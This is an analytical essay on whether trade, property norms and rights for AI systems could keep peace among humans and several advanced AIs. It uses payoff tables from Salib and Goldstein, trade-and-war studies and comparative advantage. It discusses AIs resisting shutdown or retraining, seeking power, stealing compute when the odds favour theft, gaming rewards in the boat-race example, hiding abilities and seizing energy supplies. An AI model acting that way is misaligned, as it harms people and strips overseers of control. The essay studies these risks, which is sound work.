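# Trade, property norms and countervailing power in a world with several advanced AI actors

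## The question, the actors and the ideas needed to follow it

In writing about AI, a multipolar world is one in which several actors have comparable power and none can overrule all the others, whereas in a unipolar world a single actor can. Much of the early writing on the dangers of AI focused on the unipolar case, where one system pulls far ahead and the outcome depends on whether its goals are good. The multipolar case raises the question of whether powerful actors with different goals, and no special kindness towards anyone, could still coexist peacefully.

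Some writers think trade, property norms and countervailing power could keep the peace in a world with several advanced AI actors. War destroys what the parties could have traded. Anyone who owns things gains from a general rule against taking things, and an actor that breaks the rule has to contend with all the others. These incentives don't require goodwill, which is much of their appeal, since nobody knows how to build goodwill into a machine reliably. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, would rather rely on law than on shared values. Critics reply that these forces keep the peace among humans because humans want similar things and have similar strength. Without those similarities, trade, property and mutual checks might protect the powerful AIs from one another and leave humans unprotected.

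Simple arithmetic also gives a reason to prefer several AIs to one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who call the choice between one and several the polarity problem, suppose that each new advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the rest, there is a 10 per cent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them share those values, and humans may gain further influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. With twenty AIs drawn independently, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 88 per cent, though one friendly AI among twenty may not be much protection. AIs that share a design or a training method may also well go wrong together. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes a similar point about legal liability in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's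 *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He says that a single defect can cause harm across many AI entities at once when they run on the same underlying model.

### Three kinds of actor

The question changes depending on whether "advanced AI actor" means a state that uses advanced AI, a company that does, or an AI system that pursues its own goals.

When the actors are states, the question is close to an old one in international relations, whether great powers that acquire a new source of strength will fight over it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent, and China 15 per cent, of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips on which developers train and run models. States are dangerous, but so far they have needed the work and consent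 of their populations.

A company has money and expertise but no army, and it operates under some state's laws. This raises the question of whether companies and governments can hold each other in check. Segal compares private American investment in AI of more than $109 billion in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also recounts the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a leading American developer, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply chain risk, but American forces were relying on its model, Claude, in operations in Iran at the time.

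AI systems with goals of their own are the hard case. Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts nations and corporations as human actors because they are limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a corporation with no humans in it would not be. It does not assume that they are harmless. With AI systems, cooperation has to rest on incentives where elsewhere it can rest on shared values. AI actors are also hard to count. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein point out that a million copies of one AI amount to a single decision-maker if they share a goal and can coordinate. Their article, Salib and Goldstein (2026), *AI Rights for Human Safety*, is the fullest attempt so far to model relations between humans and AIs as a game. It also notes that if two hostile groups of humans each build an AI that serves them faithfully, the AIs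 will be in conflict too, so the kinds of actor overlap.

As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer models of roughly similar strength. Chinese developers follow some months behind, and models from both countries work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It is uncertain whether the field will stay this crowded. No country appears to treat an AI system as an owner or a contracting party in its own right. Salib and Goldstein describe current law as giving AI systems neither rights nor duties and treating them as the property of whoever made them. Argentina has come closest to an exception. Its government sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents would run and which could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholder. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't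 do without humans*, found that even the most autonomous format needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. In August the government decided to amend the part on automated companies after objections, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas*. The plan was still a bill in late September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it had no precedent anywhere (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). In Kentucky, a state legislator has proposed a bill that goes in the opposite direction, confirming that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

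### Two tests of stability

"Stable" here can mean peace among the powerful, where the strongest actors do not fight or destroy one another, or human security, where humans keep their lives, their property and a say in what happens. People who argue for a multipolar world often shift from one meaning to the other.

A small example shows that peace between powerful AIs does not ensure that humans keep their property. Suppose two equally strong AI systems each hold 45 of a region's 100 units of land, and humans hold the other 10. A war between the AIs would give each an even chance of taking all 100 units, but each would lose the equivalent of 10 units in the fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. Both do better by keeping their 45, so there is peace and the humans keep their land. Now suppose the two AIs agree to divide the human land, which they can do without loss because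 the humans cannot resist. Each AI then has 50 units, while war is still worth only 40, so both have more reason to keep the peace than before, even though the humans have lost all their land.

The example assumes that humans have nothing to sell, cannot hurt anyone, and can be robbed without making either AI more nervous about the other. Most of the dispute is over whether those assumptions would hold. The two tests are related, because humans are likely to suffer if the powerful fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. Peace among the powerful therefore looks close to necessary for human security, though it is plainly not enough.

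### Misaligned AIs and incentives

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or other humans want it to have. It need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than by writing goals into it directly, so it may end up with a goal they did not intend. In one well-known case that Salib and Goldstein retell, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same few targets instead of finishing the race. An AI can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. For example, an AI that learned to gather apples and shields in a world full of monsters kept gathering shields in a world without monsters.

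Misalignment comes in degrees, and even mild cases can produce conflict. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the owner has a reason to shut it down and replace it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is shut down. Carlsmith's more general worry is that capable agents that make plans will tend to seek power whatever their goals are, since power helps with nearly all of them.

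The same reasoning explains why a misaligned AI may still respond to incentives. An agent that pursues a goal by planning will compare what different plans bring. Suppose an AI wants computing time for a project no human cares about. It can earn 50 hours by honest work, or try to steal 100 hours, with a 30 per cent chance of success and shutdown if it fails. Theft yields 30 hours on average, so the AI chooses to work. If the chance of success rises to 60 per cent, theft yields 60 hours on average, and the AI steals even though its values have not changed.

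For incentives to work, the AI must also have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law doesn't ensure this, because an AI that expects deletion or retraining whatever it does has no reason to fear a further penalty. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. They think this could work for a wide middle range of AIs, those too strong for humans to control reliably and too weak to overpower humanity at will. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Several prominent safety advocates fear that an AI with rights could not lawfully be switched off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) answer that even if AIs counted as persons, American law would permit a reversible suspension that preserves the system's weights and state. Such a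 suspension would at least leave the AI with something to lose, provided it believed that someone would eventually switch it back on.

### Payoffs, equilibria and repeated play

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists what each player gets from every combination of moves. Salib and Goldstein draw one up for humans and AIs under present law, treating all humans as one player and all AIs as the other. Each player can "attack", which means disabling the other side for good, or "ignore", which means leaving it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

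| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when each could have had 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

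Only the order of the numbers matters, and that order rests on assumptions, including that attacking is better than being caught defending. Salib and Goldstein concede that the real situation might have a different structure. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

An equilibrium can also be peaceful but grim for one side. In one variant of the table, the law protects AIs from the worst treatment but lets their owners work them for human ends. An AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it rebels, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting the AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The AI therefore obeys, and humans keep exploiting it. This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack in the original table brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 or more needed to secure its obedience and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it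 alone. If the peace does hold and the roles are reversed, humans obey and get 1,500 while the AI exploits them.

The game becomes a different one if we change one number in the original table so that a one-sided attack brings the attacker only 2,000, perhaps because the war destroys most of what the attacker wins.

| | B attacks | B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 0 |
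| **A ignores** | 0 / 2,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, named after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone. A does best to match B, holding back if B holds back and attacking if B attacks. Peace and war are therefore both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3,000*p* to A and attacking is worth 1,000 + 1,000*p*, so A keeps the peace only if *p* is above one half. Reassurance can be enough to keep the peace in a stag hunt, but it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is sure of the other's restraint still gains by attacking.

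Repetition can also sustain peace in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two players meet every year, and each ignores the other until the other attacks, then attacks every year after that. Whether peace lasts depends on the discount factor, *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one year later is worth today. With the payoffs of the first table, lasting peace is worth 3,000/(1 − *d*). An attack brings 5,000 at once and 1,000 a year afterwards, which is worth 5,000 + 1,000*d*/(1 − *d*). Peace is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more. When *d* is 0.9, peace is worth 30,000 and an attack 14,000. When *d* is 0.3, peace is worth about 4,290 and an attack about 5,430, so the players fight.

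Both impatience and any chance that the relationship will end lower *d*. A player who values next year at 0.95 of this year, but sees only an even chance that the two players will still be dealing with each other then, has an effective discount factor of 0.475, which is just too low.

All of this assumes that the victim of an attack survives to retaliate, but Salib and Goldstein define an attack as an attempt to defeat the other side permanently. If a successful attack brings the winner 5,000 every year afterwards, it beats 3,000 a year from peace at any discount factor, so patience no longer helps. The risk of failure can still keep the peace. If a failed attack leaves the attacker with nothing, attacking has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of success is above 60 per cent. Trade could also keep the peace, but it would have to raise the 3,000 until conquest is no longer worth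 the risk.

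## Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein think ordinary trade could give humans and AIs more to lose from a war than either could gain from one. They start from the first payoff table above, which they call the state of nature. In it, a side that attacks alone gets 5,000, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks, and each gets 1,000 if both attack.

These figures reflect a few beliefs about such a war. An attacker can gain because the winner takes over resources that the loser would have spent on its own goals. But attacking also uses up weapons, destroys some of those resources and risks defeat, and the waste is greatest when both sides attack. A limited attack is dangerous for an AI, since one that killed only the executive who tried to switch it off would soon face a wider coalition of humans. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit while most of the risk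 of retaliation falls on everyone else, so it will be more willing to attack than humanity as a whole should be.

### Many small contracts instead of one large promise

Humans and an AI would both gain from a promise not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it. If the AI broke the promise and won, there might be no courts left and nobody left to bring a suit. If humans broke it and won, they would have disabled the AI that had the claim. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because neither can bind itself to keep it later. Even a sincere promise doesn't help much, because the other side has no way to rely on it.

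Courts can enforce smaller deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own project. Salib and Goldstein model a single sale. If it falls through, the buyer and seller each get a payoff of 1. If it goes ahead, the buyer pays 3 for something it values at 6, and each gets a payoff of 3. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Without a contract | With an enforceable contract |
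|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays, seller delivers** | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| **Seller delivers, buyer does not pay** | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| **Buyer pays, seller does not deliver** | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| **Neither performs** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Without a contract this is another prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer who already has the goods does better by keeping the money too. With a contract, the party that breaks the deal has to pay damages, and the lawsuit leaves each with a payoff of 2. The buyer then does better by paying, and the seller by delivering, whatever the other does.

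A sale earns each side only 3, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000, but the parties can repeat a sale, whereas a successful attack ends their dealings. Salib and Goldstein therefore let the players choose between trading and attacking in every round, and add up the gains from trade. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack would have brought. A player who is sure the other won't attack now does better by trading, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

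### How patient the traders must be

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that a payoff in the last round is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would only increase the number of rounds needed. That is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of *d* per round, trading forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9996, trade overtakes attack after about 2,750 rounds. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

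How demanding this is depends on the length of a round. If the parties make one contract a day, a factor of 0.9994 per round means valuing next year at about 80 per cent of this year, a standard most people and companies meet. With one contract a week the figure is 97 per cent, and with one a year it is 99.94 per cent. The choice therefore depends on how much trade earns in a given time compared with what an attack would bring. A party that discounts next year by 5 per cent needs trade gains of at least 250 a year to forgo 5,000 from an attack, which means 84 contracts a year at 3 each.

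The risk that trade will end lowers the value of future trade, just as impatience does. Even a perfectly patient AI would therefore prefer to attack if it believed its chance of being shut down or shut out of the market was above 0.0006 in every round. With one contract a day, that is one such event every four and a half years on average, and AI companies now retire their models much sooner than that.

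A known end date makes peace even harder to sustain. If both sides know which round will be the last, each prefers to attack once fewer than 1,667 rounds remain. Each can foresee this and wants to strike a round before the other. The same reasoning repeats back to the first round, so peace never begins. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation needs an open-ended relationship, yet in their appendix it survives in a three-round game where a one-sided attack brings 10 and each round of trade brings 4, or 12 in all. It survives because they fix the attacker's total at 10 no matter when it attacks. If an AI could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18.

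The even split of the gains also matters, because peace requires both sides to prefer it. Suppose the AI is the better bargainer and takes 5.5 of the 6 units that each sale produces. It would then prefer trade after 910 rounds, but humans, earning 0.5 units a round, would prefer it only after more than 10,000. A very one-sided bargain could give humans more reason to attack than the AI has.

### Why profit is not enough without trust

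Trade worth more than 5,000 doesn't guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein point out that the new game is a stag hunt, in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. *T* denotes the total value of trading.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | *T* / *T* |

If the AI thinks humans will trade with probability *p*, trading is worth *pT* to it and attacking is worth 1,000 + 4,000*p*. It should therefore trade only if *p* is above 1,000/(*T* − 4,000). When *T* is 5,001, the total after 1,667 rounds, the AI has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that humans will trade, so even a slight suspicion can start a war that leaves both sides worse off than if they had traded.

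The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test, called risk dominance, for deciding which of two equilibria is safer. In a symmetrical game like this one, the safer move is the one with the higher expected payoff if the other player is equally likely to make either move. Trading is then worth *T*/2 and attacking is worth 3,000, so trading is safer only if *T* exceeds 6,000. That requires more than 2,000 rounds without discounting, or a discount factor above 0.9995 with it. Salib and Goldstein cite the test in favour of cooperation, but it favours attack when *T* is between 5,000 and 6,000.

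| Discount factor per round | Value of trading for ever | Confidence in the other side's restraint needed to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9990 | 3,000 | no confidence is enough |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9998 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% |

The need for trust falls quickly as trade becomes more valuable, which is the best reason to take the proposal seriously. If trade between humans and AIs is as valuable as Salib and Goldstein expect, moderate trust will be enough.

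The need for trust also helps Salib and Goldstein answer an objection from realists in international relations, who hold that states obey international law only when it suits them. On that view, the payoffs decide whether there is war, and a statute giving AIs rights would change nothing. They reply that when the same payoffs allow both peace and war, each side can learn from the law which to expect from the other. They would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI produces. Because humans would be giving up that income, the grant would be more convincing than a promise.

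However, their defence of early rights assumes that the rights would be easy to revoke, and it is hard to see how such rights could also be credible. They answer the worry that society could never take the rights back by arguing that humans would readily unite to override those rights if AIs did something frightening. An AI can foresee this too. If one system's misconduct could cost all the others their property, a law-abiding AI has to count that risk as a chance that trade will end. With daily contracts, it can tolerate at most one such event every four and a half years.

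### Which rights, and which not

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights that companies already have. The right to make contracts alone would not be enough, since an AI has no reason to make deals if its owner may confiscate the proceeds. An AI also needs to be able to sue anyone who damages it, because a trading partner who may destroy it at will can make threats instead of offers. As a historical example, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover loans from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned.

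Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden rise in an AI's power would change the payoffs and make each side doubt the other's promises. They would also deny AIs a right to reproduce, since an AI can copy itself in moments and coordinated copies could soon outnumber humanity. They oppose broad privacy rights because an AI could use them to hide new abilities, and wars are more likely when the parties misjudge each other's strength. They make no firm prediction about political rights, though foreign residents and companies often trade securely in countries where they can't vote.

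AIs would have duties as well as rights. An AI might have to log its use of computing power, give regulators copies of its weights and stay out of weapons and political influence. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much closer the breach had brought the AI to being ungovernable, even if it had harmed nobody yet. But these rules bind AIs, not the developers who build the next generation, and those developers could change the balance of power just as suddenly by releasing a stronger model.

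A more modest law, which only forbade people to delete AIs or rewrite their goals, would at best lead to the fragile peace described earlier, in which AIs obey and humans exploit them. Every protection takes from humans about as much as it gives the AI, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it when the burden grows. The way humans treat farm animals gives further reason for doubt. The peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit AIs, because an AI would do better to attack if humans became kinder and left AIs alone.

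Contracts are supposed to avoid this problem because both parties gain from them. Humanity as a whole would gain, but the company that owns the AI might not. Today the company is entitled to everything its AI produces, and under the proposal the company would have to bargain for a share. The companies with the most to lose would also be among those best able to oppose the law.

### What trade has done among humans

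The research on trade and war mostly concerns states, so it bears more directly on peace between countries that use AI than on peace between humans and AIs. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), Oneal and Russett studied pairs of states from 1885 to 1992. They found that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations each made militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force) less frequent, and not only during the Cold War. *Democracy and International Peace*, a student's essay on the study, puts the sample at about 150,000 observations. Oneal and Russett rated each pair's trade ties by how much the less dependent state relied on them, which fits the point that peace needs both sides to prefer it. They left out 1915 to 1920 and 1940 to 1946, which removed most of the two world wars from the data.

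Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) covers 1870 to 1938 and reaches nearly the opposite result. Her data contain 14,341 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. After allowing for shared borders, type of government, relative strength and alliances, she found that extensive economic ties made disputes more likely. Countries that trade a lot have more to quarrel about, and a government that knows its partner depends heavily on the trade may feel free to demand more. Peace was most likely where each partner depended on the other. She found no effect on war, but 14 wars are too few to rule out a moderate one.

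Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, answered such challenges with data from 1950 to 1992. When they applied the critics' methods to all pairs of states, they too found no link between trade and peace. They found one when they limited the sample to politically relevant pairs, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a great power. That restriction is sensible, since Paraguay and Nepal would stay at peace whether they traded or not, but the result depends heavily on the sample. Baum and Beck (2000), in *Trade and Conflict in the Cold War Era*, let the effect vary with the amount of trade and found that more trade went with more conflict in some ranges and less in others.

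Salib and Goldstein cite Barbieri and Schneider's *Globalization and Peace* (1999) for the claim that about twice as many studies find that trade promotes peace as find the opposite. But the review reports that the most recent formal models predicted a negligible effect, and that at least one important model predicted more conflict. It also found no convincing explanation for the conflicting empirical results, apart from differences in samples, data and methods. A count of studies on each side is therefore weak evidence.

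Later work has looked for the conditions under which trade promotes peace. *Does Globalization Contribute to Peace?* (Schneider, Barbieri and Gleditsch, 2003) concludes that trade pacifies some relationships and not others, depending largely on whether the states are democratic, which goods they trade and how much influence the military has over political decisions. This makes sense if trade discourages war through people who would lose from the fighting and can influence their government. An AI that owned the traded goods and made its own decisions would bear the loss directly, but a state's leaders might give that loss little weight if they could fight with AI-run forces and ignore their merchants.

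The First World War is the standard counterexample to the claim that trade prevents war. International trade had expanded for decades before 1914, and Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, yet they went to war. Salib and Goldstein list it among the wars that a declining power arguably started before its rival could grow stronger. One war doesn't refute the claim that trade makes war less likely on average, but one sufficiently destructive war can outweigh many years of peace. The attacks in Salib and Goldstein's game are meant to be final.

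Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from within countries. They report that the economist Saumitra Jha found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading with each other. An effect that lasts so long probably works through customs and institutions as well as through the immediate profits from trade. AIs might not acquire such customs, and humans and AIs have had little time to form them together.

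The best-designed study on their list is Jha and Shayo's *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before the Israeli election of March 2015, Jha and Shayo randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group of 309 or a treatment group of 1,036. Most of the treated voters received Israeli or Palestinian stocks worth about $50 or $100, and the rest received a voucher to invest. Each week, for up to seven weeks, they could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys. When they later asked participants what the study might show, only one mentioned the election.

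Among the 1,311 people whose votes Jha and Shayo could establish, 30.9 per cent of the treatment group voted for left-wing parties, which favoured restarting the peace process, compared with 24.8 per cent of the control group. Right-wing parties, which were sceptical of it, won 31.2 per cent of the treatment group and 35.8 per cent of the control group. Adjusting for earlier votes and personal characteristics barely changed these differences, though the statistical evidence was weaker for the fall in the right-wing vote than for the rise in the left-wing vote. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

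This is good evidence that owning shares can change how people see a conflict, but it is weaker evidence about trade between enemies than Salib and Goldstein's summary suggests. Each participant who received stocks held a single stock or index fund from one side, not a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks as they describe, and Jha and Shayo found similar overall effects for Israeli and Palestinian assets. Participants who had to sell before election day shifted at least as much as those who still held their shares, so the shift did not depend on a personal stake in the result. It seems to have happened partly because participants became more aware of what the conflict was costing Israel's economy. An AI that already calculates the economic cost of war accurately would learn nothing from such an exercise.

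### One player, growing spoils and the middle range

Salib and Goldstein defend treating all AIs as one player partly by arguing that the first human-level AI may crowd out investment in rivals. So far, investment in rivals has grown instead. Humanity is certainly not a single player. Suppose 100 companies and governments could each start a war with AIs, and each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any round. The combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 per round, which reduces the value of trade to 3,000 for an otherwise patient AI. The AI would then do better to attack, even though the human organisations it deals with are almost always peaceful. But having several AIs could make attacks less attractive, since an attacker might have to fight other AIs that profit from trade with the victim.

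Another weak point in Salib and Goldstein's game is that an attack brings 5,000 however rich the victim has become, even though they expect the gains from trade to become astronomical in the long run. At a discount factor of 0.9998, future trade is worth 15,000. If an attacker could instead seize everything the other side had saved from its sales, the spoils would reach that level after about 3,330 rounds, or nine years of daily contracts. The prospect of war at that point would make both sides nervous well before it. An AI that grows stronger also becomes more likely to win, which raises the expected value of attacking even if the spoils stay the same.

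Salib and Goldstein reply that the gains from trade can grow too. The more an AI can achieve with an hour of computing, the more it gains by paying someone else to do its less important work. If the gain from each round of trade grows as fast as the spoils of war, attacking becomes no more tempting than before. Humans could also keep an AI's expected losses from war high, for instance with an off-switch that works only some of the time. Whether the gains from trade or the spoils of war would grow faster is an empirical question that nobody can settle yet.

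They expect rights to make little difference outside the middle range of AI power. If the first candidates for rights are already above that range, they write, "We are dead either way." But they place the range's upper limit very high. An AI would be beyond these incentives only if it could win quickly, with little loss to itself and without damaging what it wanted to seize, or if it had no use for anything humans could offer.

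They concede that rights could help an AI become more powerful. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, invest its earnings in its own power and attack once it no longer needed the trade. They argue that without rights, war would have come at once, so the delay is a gain unless the AI grows strong enough in the meantime to make the later war much worse. This argument assumes that both sides would attack under current law. If the situation under current law is already a stag hunt, or if developers can keep control of their systems by other means, the peaceful years can't be credited to the rights, and the AI's extra power only adds to the danger.

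The lower edge of the range may also matter more than the upper one. An AI would stop trading once humans had nothing left that it wanted to buy, even if it wasn't invincible. Humans now own the computers and power stations that an AI would want, and could sell them for a time. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade in resources protects humans only until the resources have changed hands. After that, the gain of 3 per round has to come from human work.

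## Whether humans would still have anything to sell

Once humans have sold their land, chips and power stations, they have only their work left to trade. Economists often argue that an AI that does every job better might still pay for that work, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would, even if the partner can make everything with fewer resources. Unless the two face exactly the same trade-offs, each has a comparative advantage in something, and both can gain by trading.

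### What comparative advantage promises

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which energy is the only input. A human needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and the same amount to make a short video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

| | One hamburger | One video | Hamburgers given up to make a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
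| **AI** | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is better at making both hamburgers and videos, but the human gives up fewer hamburgers to make a video. Suppose the human makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers. The human has spent 10,000 joules to get hamburgers that would otherwise have taken 20,000. The AI has spent 10 joules making the hamburgers and received a video that would have taken it 20. Both are better off at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

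On the same numbers, the human might earn very little. The AI will never pay more than 20 joules for a video, because it can make one itself for that. A human body needs about 10 million joules a day, or some 2,400 kilocalories. Even a human who could turn all of that energy into videos would make only 1,000 a day. They would be worth at most 20,000 joules to the AI, which is 0.2 per cent of what the human needs to stay alive. Payment in hamburgers wouldn't help. The 5 joules for a hamburger can cover only the work of assembling it, because the food itself contains around a million joules, which the human would also have to pay for where energy is scarce.

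Comparative advantage therefore implies some gain from trade, but that gain may be far too small to live on. The energy that keeps the human in the example making 1,000 videos a day would let the AI make 500,000, so the human can survive only by owning some other source of energy, such as a farm. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about employment: the principle doesn't determine how many jobs remain, how much they pay or who gets the gains.

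### When human work would pay for a living

For 1,000 videos a day to cover the human's upkeep, each would have to save the AI something worth 10,000 joules, 500 times as much as in the example. That could happen if the AI were short of a resource that humans don't use. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) thinks computing power could be that resource, because its supply is limited at any time and human brains and muscles use none of it.

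Smith imagines a unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of work in a one-hour doctor's appointment, compared with $200 for a human doctor. The same unit could instead produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient and the human does some other job worth less than $200, they produce less than $1,200, so the human keeps the medical job despite producing only a fifth as much as the AI would in it.

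But the human keeps the job only while AI has much more valuable uses elsewhere. Suppose the supply of computing power grows until the best other use for another unit is worth $700. Using that unit to replace the doctor would add $800, even if the doctor then did nothing. Smith answers that a society with more AI is richer and will spend its wealth on new uses for AI, so the cost of diverting AI to lesser work never falls to zero. That may well be true, but a cost above zero may still be too low to support a wage a human can live on.

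When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs for everyone were possible, not guaranteed. His main worry is energy, which humans and AIs both need. If more energy were all it took to make more computing power, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could no longer afford food. He thinks something else will probably limit computing power first, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve, and he now favours laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use.

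Recent estimates suggest that computing power is scarce today but may not stay scarce for long. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once. That is far fewer than the world's more than three billion workers, but the same chips could run billions of agents built on efficient open models. Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $1,300 with AI today would cost $100 in a year and about $8 in two.

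Salib and Goldstein extend Smith's reasoning to AIs with goals of their own. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than humans at everything this requires, including maintaining its own computers. There are infinitely many primes, so it never runs out of valuable work. It can copy itself, so it isn't short of time, but each copy needs chips and electricity.

Whether an AI that wants to search for primes hires humans depends on whether it is shorter of chips or energy. Suppose a day's maintenance of its servers would take the AI two hours of chip time and 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A human could do the same work with no chip time and about 3 kilowatt-hours of food. If the AI is short of chips, it will hire the human, because it gains two hours to search for primes and gives up only one extra kilowatt-hour. If it is short of energy, it will do the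 job itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that an energy-limited AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that comparative advantage could last however intelligent AIs become, as long as they remain short of some resource that human work uses little of, and still benefit from having more of it. Humans might also remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than people expect, because training data for certain jobs is hard to collect and robots may be worse than human hands at delicate work. An AI trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. If AI labour stayed expensive, most people would keep hiring one another.

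Trade also requires that dealing with humans take little time and carry little risk. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out that a strong AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person. Humans might also waste the materials or harm the people they work on. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, even if the AI could be doing something more valuable with its time.

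Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples shows how easily such costs can outweigh the gains from trade. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 in fees. Instead she pays Betty, an accountant, $300 to do it in an hour. Alice saves $200, which she earns in 12 minutes. If explaining her finances to Betty and checking the result takes longer than that, she would do better to do the return herself. If it takes more than half an hour, hiring Betty wouldn't be worthwhile however much Alice earned, because she would spend more time dealing with Betty than doing the return. An AI whose time is extremely valuable may likewise lose by hiring humans, because supervising them could take it longer than doing the work.

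### Why an AI might take instead of trade

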